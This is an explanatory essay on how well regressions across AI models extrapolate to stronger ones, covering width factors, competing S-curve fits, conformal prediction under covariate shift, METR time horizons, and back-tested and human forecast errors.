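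In an invented example, twenty language models are evenly spaced over four orders of magnitude of training compute, so the largest used 10,000 times as much as the smallest. Measured in powers of ten above the smallest model's compute, x runs from 0 to 4, x̄ is 2 and Sxx is 29.5. The target model will use 100 times as much compute as the largest, so x* is 6. The width factor in the table, which multiplies σ, is the square root of the bracket.

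| Position of the target | x* | Width factor |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the models | 2 | 1.02 |
| Level with the largest model | 4 | 1.09 |
| 100 times beyond the largest | 6 | 1.26 |
| 10,000 times beyond the largest | 8 | 1.51 |

If σ is 5 percentage points, the standard deviation rises from 5.1 points at the centre to 6.3 at the target. This increase is very small for a prediction 100 times beyond the data because the formula assumes the straight line is correct, so the increase reflects only uncertainty about where the line runs. If scores rise by 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute up to the largest existing model, but by only 5 points beyond it, the forecast will be 10 points too high, and the formula does not account for that error.

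More data of the same kind make the interval narrower without making this error less likely. With 200 models over the same range, the width factor at x* = 6 falls to 1.03, although none of the extra models is closer to the target. Putting ten of the original twenty models at each end of the range would instead lower the factor to 1.12, but with none in the middle, they could not reveal a bend in the line.

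Ruan and colleagues used a related formula to find small sets of models that take few resources to test. In their fit, 12 well-chosen models predicted about as well as all 47. Their criterion minimizes the average error over models already in the collection, so it doesn't select the best set for predicting a distant target.

Extrapolating further also increases an error that the formula leaves out. Sansom and colleagues noted for climate models that noise in the predictor flattens the fitted line. The resulting bias is zero at the centre of the data and grows steadily with distance from it. If the compute figures for the twenty invented models are typically wrong by a factor of two, the slope is about 6% too low, and the forecast at x* = 6 is about 2.3 points too low for a target whose compute is known exactly.

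### Three curves through the same points

A straight line can't be right for ever when the response is a test score, because no score exceeds 100%. Suppose the twenty invented models score between about 10% and 50%, and consider three curves a forecaster might fit:

line: 10 + 10x
S-curve with a ceiling of 100%: 100 / (1 + e^(1.95 − 0.5x))
S-curve with a ceiling of 60%: 60 / (1 + e^(1.56 − 0.78x))

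| Curve | Smallest model (x = 0) | Middle (x = 2) | Largest model (x = 4) | Target (x = 6) | Further target (x = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 12% | 28% | 51% | 74% | 89% |
| S-curve, ceiling 60% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 57% | 59% |

Within the range of the data, the curves differ by at most 3 points. If individual models scatter by 5 points, twenty of them can't reliably show which curve is right. At the target, the forecasts differ by 17 points, nearly three times the standard deviation that the formula gives for the line. The S-curve with the higher ceiling predicts more than the line at x* = 6, so choosing an S-curve is not always cautious.

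The choice of curve matters much less within the range of compute that existing models cover. Zhang and colleagues compared an S-curve, a more flexible smooth curve and a staircase with a separate constant level for each band of compute. When predicting newer models within that range, the three were within 2% of each other on one of the two measures of error. Beyond the range, the staircase gives no basis for predicting the height of the next step.

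Forecasters often set the ceiling before fitting the curve. Ruan and colleagues let the height of their S-curve vary only between 80% and 100% of the scale, which ruled out a ceiling of 60%, and the fitted value was usually 100%. That restriction may be reasonable for a well-made benchmark, but the forecaster has to justify it with knowledge of the benchmark, because models still far from the ceiling provide little evidence of where it is.

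A recent experiment shows the curves diverging in practice. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it examples to imitate. One run used mathematics problems, and another added a smaller set of coding problems. The researchers fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to performance against the logarithm of compute over the first 200 training steps, where the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, at nearly twice the compute.

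The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, so the S-curve predicted its average score better and the line overshot by a growing amount. Both runs had started from the same model, and a good early fit didn't show which curve each would follow. Cheng and colleagues derived both curves as approximations to the same simplified theory of training. Either should fit well over a short enough stretch, so a good fit is weak evidence that a curve will hold beyond it.

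The same problem arises when forecasters put the release date on the horizontal axis. The research non-profit METR publishes a series of estimates called *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's time horizon is the length of software task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR fits exponential growth to these horizons. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* and found that the curve's steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

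An S-curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling must have been below about five hours. Horizons did not level off at that ceiling. By March 2026, METR was testing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the news site The Decoder reports that its estimated horizon was at least 16 hours, on a larger set of tasks.

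Ge and colleagues presented the curve as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and wrote that data alone could not rule out either shape. METR objects to such fits because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes". This is a good reason to distrust an estimated ceiling, but a ceiling may still exist.

### Where no model has the target's x

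If a future model and twenty existing ones were fully exchangeable, the future model would have only a 1 in 21 chance of having the most compute. A forecaster who already knows that it will have the most can't judge them fully exchangeable. The forecaster can still judge them conditionally exchangeable, since this places no limit on x*. But this implies only that the future model's y should be like that of other models with the same x, and no existing model has that x. The forecaster could be right that the target is an ordinary model for its compute and still not know how ordinary models perform at that compute. All three invented curves are compatible with conditional exchangeability.

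Within the range of existing models, a prediction can draw on models with similar x. Beyond that range, it depends on the assumed curve. A straight line has only two unknowns, so small models help determine its height everywhere, including at values of x that no model has reached. The information they provide about the target therefore comes from assuming that the line is straight.

Statisticians have ways of predicting for a population that differs from the one in the data, but these methods have limits. Conformal prediction builds an interval from past errors without assuming a normal distribution. The forecaster fits a curve to some models, measures how far it misses others, and makes the interval wide enough to cover most of those misses. With twenty held-out models, a 90% interval extends above and below the curve by the nineteenth-smallest miss. It contains y* at least 90% of the time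 if the target is exchangeable with the held-out models.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) let the target come from a population with a different mix of x values, provided that y depends on x in the same way in both populations. They weight each held-out case by w(x), which is how common its x is in the target's population divided by how common it is in the data. In a test on noise measurements from aircraft wing sections, ordinary 90% intervals contained 90.2% of new cases with the original mix, but only 82.2% after they changed the mix. Using the correct weights raised this to 90.8%.

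This repair requires overlap, meaning that any x the target might have must also be possible in the population that supplied the data. As overlap shrinks, the estimate depends mostly on fewer cases. If the weights rise tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, the twenty invented models provide only about as much information as four equally weighted ones.

The target also has a weight, which grows without limit as models like it become increasingly rare. Because nobody has seen the target's miss, the method treats that miss as infinitely large. If twenty held-out models have a weight of 1 each, a target weight above about 2.2 makes up more than a tenth of the total, and the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide. That interval is useless to a forecaster, but it is the correct result for a method that assumes nothing about the curve.

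Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, drop the requirement that y depend on x in the same way and work out how much reliability an interval can lose. With weights wᵢ chosen in advance, the probability that the interval contains y* falls short of its target by at most

Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ measures how easily one could detect a swap between the target and model i. It is 0 if the swap changes no probability and 1 if the swap is always detectable. When the target is known to lie beyond every model, every dᵢ is 1. With twenty equally weighted models, the bound is then 20/21, or about 95%, so a nominal 90% interval might never contain y*.

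Barber and colleagues also prove a sharper bound that compares only the residuals. Under this bound, an unusual x* does no harm by itself if the curve misses the target by about as much as it misses the models. But the forecaster doesn't know whether that holds beyond the data. Their weights are more useful for gradual drift, where a forecaster can favour recent models because they probably differ less from the next one.

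### When compute starts to buy something else

A curve fitted to existing models can mispredict stronger ones because its shape was wrong from the start, or because developers change their methods. Until 2024, most of the compute used to train a language model went into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers have since used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through problems, starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024.

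Researchers usually describe pre-training with a power law, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate in reinforcement learning with an S-curve that has its own ceiling. The same total compute can therefore produce different results depending on how a developer divides it between the two. Many fits, including that of Zhang and colleagues, count only pre-training compute. Zhang and colleagues found that pre-trained models were already close to the best fully trained ones on a test of knowledge but far below them on hard mathematics. Training after pre-training can therefore shift the curve a lot for one test and hardly at all for another.

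Ge and colleagues built this change into a second statistical model, which treats a model's time horizon as its basic ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, each following its own S-curve. Growth can stay fast as long as a new technology takes off when an older one levels off. In their fit, the curve for basic ability is steepest in November 2024 and the curve for reasoning is steepest in June 2026. If this account is right, anyone who extends the overall trend is assuming that further breakthroughs will arrive about as often, and help about as much, as earlier ones did. That is another judgement of exchangeability, this time about inventions, and there have been very few large inventions to base it on.

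Using more compute when running a model also weakens the link between training compute and performance. A developer can let the same model reason for longer or make many attempts. In one planning task, a model that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics succeeded in 9.9% of single attempts but solved 51% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. A system that could recognize the correct attempts would score far higher with no extra training.

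Which of two models scores higher can depend on how many attempts they get. On several mathematics benchmarks, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that models solved in a single attempt but lowered the share they solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. A curve fitted to scores from brief attempts therefore may not apply to a future model that its developer tests with a much larger computing budget. Ruan and colleagues said their study did not cover running models with more computation.

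Climate scientists face a similar danger at tipping points, where a small push causes a large change, such as the collapse of an ocean current. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* points out that two climate models can agree closely before such a point and differ greatly after it. A constraint tested only under moderate warming may therefore fail under stronger warming, even if the Earth's x* is ordinary. Climate models can simulate some tipping points in advance, but AI forecasters have no way to simulate a training method that nobody has invented.

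### Measured ability in place of compute

Predicting from benchmark scores, as Ruan and colleagues do, helps with changes of regime. If a new method raises simple and difficult abilities together, the model moves along the curve it shares with other models. In their tests, ability measured this way predicted the performance of stronger models much better than training compute did.

Until a model exists, forecasters have to extrapolate its ability from compute. Any error in that extrapolation carries into the final forecast, multiplied by the slope of the curve relating ability to task performance. Once someone has tested the model on simple benchmarks, this step is unnecessary. But if it is the strongest model so far, its ability still lies beyond the data from earlier models, and forecasters still have to choose a curve.

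The curve relating ability to performance on the task can also change with the training method. Cheng and colleagues trained two language models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Two models could therefore match on a score weighted heavily toward mathematics but differ on the task the forecaster cares about.

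Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, dealt with a possible change of this kind by choosing which models to include. Before METR published a result, Donahue predicted a 16-hour horizon for Claude Mythos from general capability scores, using a fit to the 14 reasoning-era models among the 19 available. METR's estimate was consistent with this. But to leave out the five older models, Donahue had to judge that Claude Mythos belonged with the other 14, and a forecaster can't know in advance that the next model will belong with them.

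A scale of ability may also reach its maximum at the frontier, where the forecast needs it. The main component of ability in Ruan and colleagues' study spans at least five orders of magnitude of compute, but it has an upper limit because a model can't score more than 100% on any benchmark. Two models at that limit would have the same x even if they differed greatly on harder tasks. The target would then no longer lie outside the data, but its x* would no longer be informative.

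Time horizons have no fixed maximum, but METR can measure them only up to the length of its longest tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and the 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A forecaster who used such a horizon as x* would be extrapolating from a point known only to within a factor of about six.

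Equal steps on the scale may not mean equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody can yet check whether the scale has another flat or steep stretch among tasks longer than those in the set.

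## How well have regressions across AI models predicted stronger ones?

Forecasters can test an extrapolation without waiting for the next model by leaving out the strongest or newest models they have, fitting the curve to the rest and measuring its error on those they left out. These back-tests are inexpensive, and AI researchers have run several. Forecasts published before the target model existed are rarer, but they are better evidence because nobody could have adjusted the method to fit the result.

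### Hiding the stronger models

Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the 47 of their 77 models that had used no more training compute than Llama-2 7B, a fairly small model from Meta. They then predicted the performance of the other 30, the largest of which had used 75 times as much. They chose tasks on which small models do little better than guessing and larger ones improve abruptly, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Ability measured on simple benchmarks predicted the rise well, even when all the models in the fit performed poorly. On two arithmetic tasks, so many models below the cut-off were nearly perfect that the test was trivial, so the team lowered the cut-off to a quarter of that compute. The method did less well on transliterating words into phonetic symbols, possibly because none of the benchmarks covers that skill.

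For agent tasks, the team held out the top 10% of models on each of two benchmarks and predicted their scores from models that scored at least 10 points lower. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. The predictions were close, but there were only one or two models to predict on each benchmark. When the team held out 20% of the models on the first benchmark, the predictions were somewhat too low.

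A split by compute is also easier than a real forecast, because the fit can include models with newer training recipes than the ones it predicts. Here the fit included a small Gemma model from 2024, while the hidden models included BLOOM, a very large model from 2022. The team also chose to use three components of ability partly because three gave the best predictions across these same tasks.

Advance predictions avoid both problems. Ruan and colleagues tested their published formulas on the 20 newer models they collected by 1 September 2024. The formulas stayed accurate on the tasks with abrupt improvement, including for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model of the time. They were "a bit off" for school mathematics problems that models answered without working through the steps, but still beat predictions from compute. This is a success, but the test covers only the four months after publication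 and closed eleven days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

### Forecasting the frontier from a date

Those tests used each target's measured ability, but Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict models' scores before anyone could measure the models. They compared six methods of predicting a benchmark score. Each method uses either training compute or release date, and predicts the score directly or by first predicting a measure of general ability. That measure is either the first principal component of scores on other benchmarks or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two answers.

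They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first using a regression fitted to all the earlier groups. Only frontier models counted as targets. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

| Starting point | Straight to the benchmark | Through the Arena rating | Through the principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
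| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

A model's release date is a surprisingly good predictor, probably because it reflects better methods as well as more compute. But some test windows lasted only two months and contained few frontier models. Using such a small test to pick the best of six prediction methods also makes the chosen one look slightly more accurate than it is.

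Pimpale and colleagues then used the method based on the Arena rating, for which more data were public, to forecast agents' benchmark scores for January 2026. Because scores depend heavily on the software around the model, they made separate forecasts for simple and highly tuned agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, solved about 33% of the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified with their simple set-up and 62% with the best public one. For tuned agents, they predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, a set of computer security challenges.

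The best Cybench score at the end of 2025 was 82%, according to Epoch AI, so the forecast was 16 points too low. Pimpale and colleagues expected tuned agents to reach 90% around December 2026. An S-curve through their two forecasts reaches 82% in about July 2026, so the real score came about six months early. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was probably too high, since Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The two misses have a typical size of about 12 points, or 1.3 times the back-test error for that route. With only two targets, that ratio is uncertain by roughly half.

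*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses language models as judges to compare pairs of models by their work on benchmarks that have become too easy. Its back-test, from October 2026, used each half-year's models as the reference for predicting eight models from the next half-year. The error varied a great deal between periods and was large in early 2025, when reasoning models arrived and earlier judges underestimated them. In other tests, the judges' predictions did extend to more capable models and to closed ones. This suggests that a change of training method increased the error more than a rise in ability alone.

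### Trends through time

The best-known trend is the growth of METR's time horizons. In METR's original dataset, released in March 2025, horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) re-estimated many horizons with a larger set of tasks, so the trend can be compared with two sets of results. The projections below start from the measured horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and double it every 196 days.

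| Model | Days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Projected, old tasks | Measured, old tasks | Projected, new tasks | Measured, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 67 min | 94 min | 72 min | 121 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 87 | 76 min | 86 min | 82 min | 101 min |
| GPT-5 | 164 | 100 min | 138 min | 107 min | 214 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 273 | 147 min | 289 min | 158 min | 320 min |

Every measured horizon is above its projection. However, all four projections start from the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so if that estimate is too low by chance, all four are too low. Measurement error is also large. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the new tasks is 170 to 729 minutes, and the projection is just below it. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost exactly matched its projection on the old tasks, with a horizon of 122 minutes.

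The change of tasks altered the trend even though no new models were added. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 shortened from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so part of the apparent prediction error may come from the tasks used to measure the models.

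The choice of starting year now matters more than the choice of task set. Doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days mean growth of about 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. METR published all three trends before Claude Mythos Preview came out in April 2026, so that model can be used to test them. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, the trends predict horizons of roughly 9, 11 and 15 hours. The fastest trend came closest to METR's estimate of at least 16 hours, but the interval around that estimate contains all three predictions.

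METR has not replaced its task set since then, and its running page, last updated in May 2026, has no time horizon for some later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Time horizons therefore provide little evidence about the rest of the year.

The trend in the best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index also changed slope, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 a year afterwards, though the values from before 2023 are very uncertain. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024. At 8 points a year, the best score would have reached about 146 by November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. The lower end of the uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro is 151.5, so measurement error doesn't explain the gap.

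Ho and colleagues found that their forecasts would also have underestimated progress over the most recent year. Adding about 100 benchmark results from before 2023, when progress was slower, made the underestimate worse.

Some evidence suggests that the change of slope Epoch AI found is real and not a result of looking for one. Epoch AI compared eight possible trends, including a single straight line, a line with a break, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. Its main conclusions stayed the same when it repeated the comparison with four ways of preparing the data, one of which prevents more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. METR's trend also steepened, by 40% in October 2024, which is some support, although both measures depend on which tasks people chose to test.

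Reasoning models are the usual explanation for the break. Since they appeared, the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But the index began rising faster five months before the first reasoning model came out, so the dates don't fit perfectly. Nobody could have located the break at the time, in April 2024, because the evidence for it comes from models released later.

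A single trend for the whole industry can be right on average but wrong for a particular developer, because trends differ between companies. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. A forecaster who knew about the extra compute could have expected at least some of that gap. Globaia reports that METR, in a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, estimated that progress there had about doubled.

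### Forecasts made by people

Errors in human forecasts don't measure how well a regression works, because forecasters may look at fitted trends but also adjust for what they expect to change.

For the end of 2025, the median human forecast was nearly exact on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (forecast 40%, actual 40.7%). It was too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use (60%, actual 72.6%), and on Cybench (62%, actual 82%), as Epoch AI reports. The regression by Pimpale and colleagues had nearly the same error on Cybench as the human forecast.

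Forecasts were less accurate the following year. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and Todd. In August 2025, Todd predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

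Todd gives two reasons that also apply to fitted curves. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts lay halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also read low scores on the wrong scale. Benchmark scores usually follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Progress does not always beat predictions. Almost everyone in Todd's review underestimated it, but *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, included many numerical predictions for 2025 that were too fast overall. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%.

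### A benchmark on which every model scores near zero

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that set-up and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

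A regression fitted in March could not have predicted this. The fitted curves use the log-odds of success, which change a lot with small differences in score below 1%. Going from 0.1% to 0.9% changes the log-odds as much as going from 50% to 90%, so a few tasks solved by luck would change the slope drastically.

A forecaster who wanted to borrow a slope from other benchmarks would have found very different ones in the formulas that Ruan and colleagues published. For each tenfold increase in compute (measured as the amount a Llama-2 model would need for the same ability), the log-odds rise by 1.0 on AgentBench, 2.3 on the Persian questions and 5.5 on three-digit subtraction. If the best model scores 0.5% on a new test, reaching 79% requires the log-odds to rise by 6.6.

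| Slope borrowed from | Tenfold increases needed | Increase in equivalent compute |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 1.2 | about 16 times |
| Persian questions | 2.9 | about 700 times |
| AgentBench | 6.6 | about 4 million times |

In March, the forecaster could have concluded that near-zero scores were as compatible with a very fast rise as with a slow one. That is still useful, because it means a score under 1% shouldn't be treated as evidence that success is far away. Ruan and colleagues did better with their weak models because they had dozens of them, some already scoring above the level of guessing. When very few models scored above that level, as on the Persian questions, their intervals could widen too.

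### Misses in one direction

Most of these misses were underestimates. The fits were too low for agents on AgentBench and Cybench, time horizons in 2025, the Capabilities Index after 2024 and reasoning models in early 2025. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was the main exception. Such a one-sided record would be unlikely if the misses were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low.

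The large misses are not independent, though. Nearly all of them come from the same two years, when developers adopted reinforcement learning on a large scale, and this one change could account for most of them. The back-tests summarized by a typical error also don't show whether each prediction was too high or too low, so a fair count of misses in each direction isn't possible. The record supports the claim that fits made before the change were too low for models built after it. It is much weaker evidence that predictions will also be too low after the next large change.

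A forecaster can still use past misses to estimate a discrepancy, the allowance that climate statisticians have to set by judgement. For each earlier target j, write

dⱼ = outcome − forecast.

If the forecast errors scatter around zero, the average of their squares estimates the discrepancy's variance. If they are all positive or all negative, the forecaster must either add their average to the next forecast or treat them as evidence that the slope is wrong.

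METR's data show how much this choice matters. On the new tasks, the forecasts missed by 0.75 doublings of the horizon for o3, 0.31 for Claude Opus 4, 1.00 for GPT-5 and 1.02 for Claude Opus 4.5. In January 2026, a forecaster could have used these misses to correct a forecast for a model due in early April, 407 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release. The ranges below are plus or minus one standard deviation and exclude the error in the starting point.

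| Treatment of the four misses | Forecast for April 2026 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 4.2 hours | – |
| Keep the centre and widen the range | 4.2 hours | 2.4–7.5 hours |
| Add the average miss | 7.2 hours | 5.6–9.3 hours |
| Let the miss grow in proportion to time | 15 hours | 10–23 hours |

Only the last treatment comes close to METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, because a trend with too low a slope misses by more each month. A forecaster who only widened the range, the usual way to express doubt about a regression, would have been confidently wrong. But four points are too few to establish that misses grow in proportion to time. A forecaster who assumes they do is replacing the old trend with a new one, with a doubling time of about 104 days, that can fail in the same way.

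Pooling errors from many models gives more data, but correlated errors add less information than independent ones. Suppose a forecaster predicts eight targets in each of five half-years, and errors within a half-year have a correlation of 0.7 because a new method affects them all. Each set of eight is then worth about 1.4 independent errors, and all forty are worth about seven. Errors also vary between benchmarks, so a discrepancy estimated on one may not apply to another. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing scores on 133 benchmarks, therefore estimates the reliability of each prediction separately, using features of the benchmark and the model and how much different prediction methods disagree.

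Disagreement between methods is a useful warning when they make different assumptions. It would have given little warning on Cybench, where the regression and the median human forecast were only 4 points apart and both at least 16 points too low. For errors that all the methods share, the forecaster has to rely on past changes of regime. The move to reasoning models is the only large one that these tests cover, and one change is not enough to estimate how much such changes vary in size.
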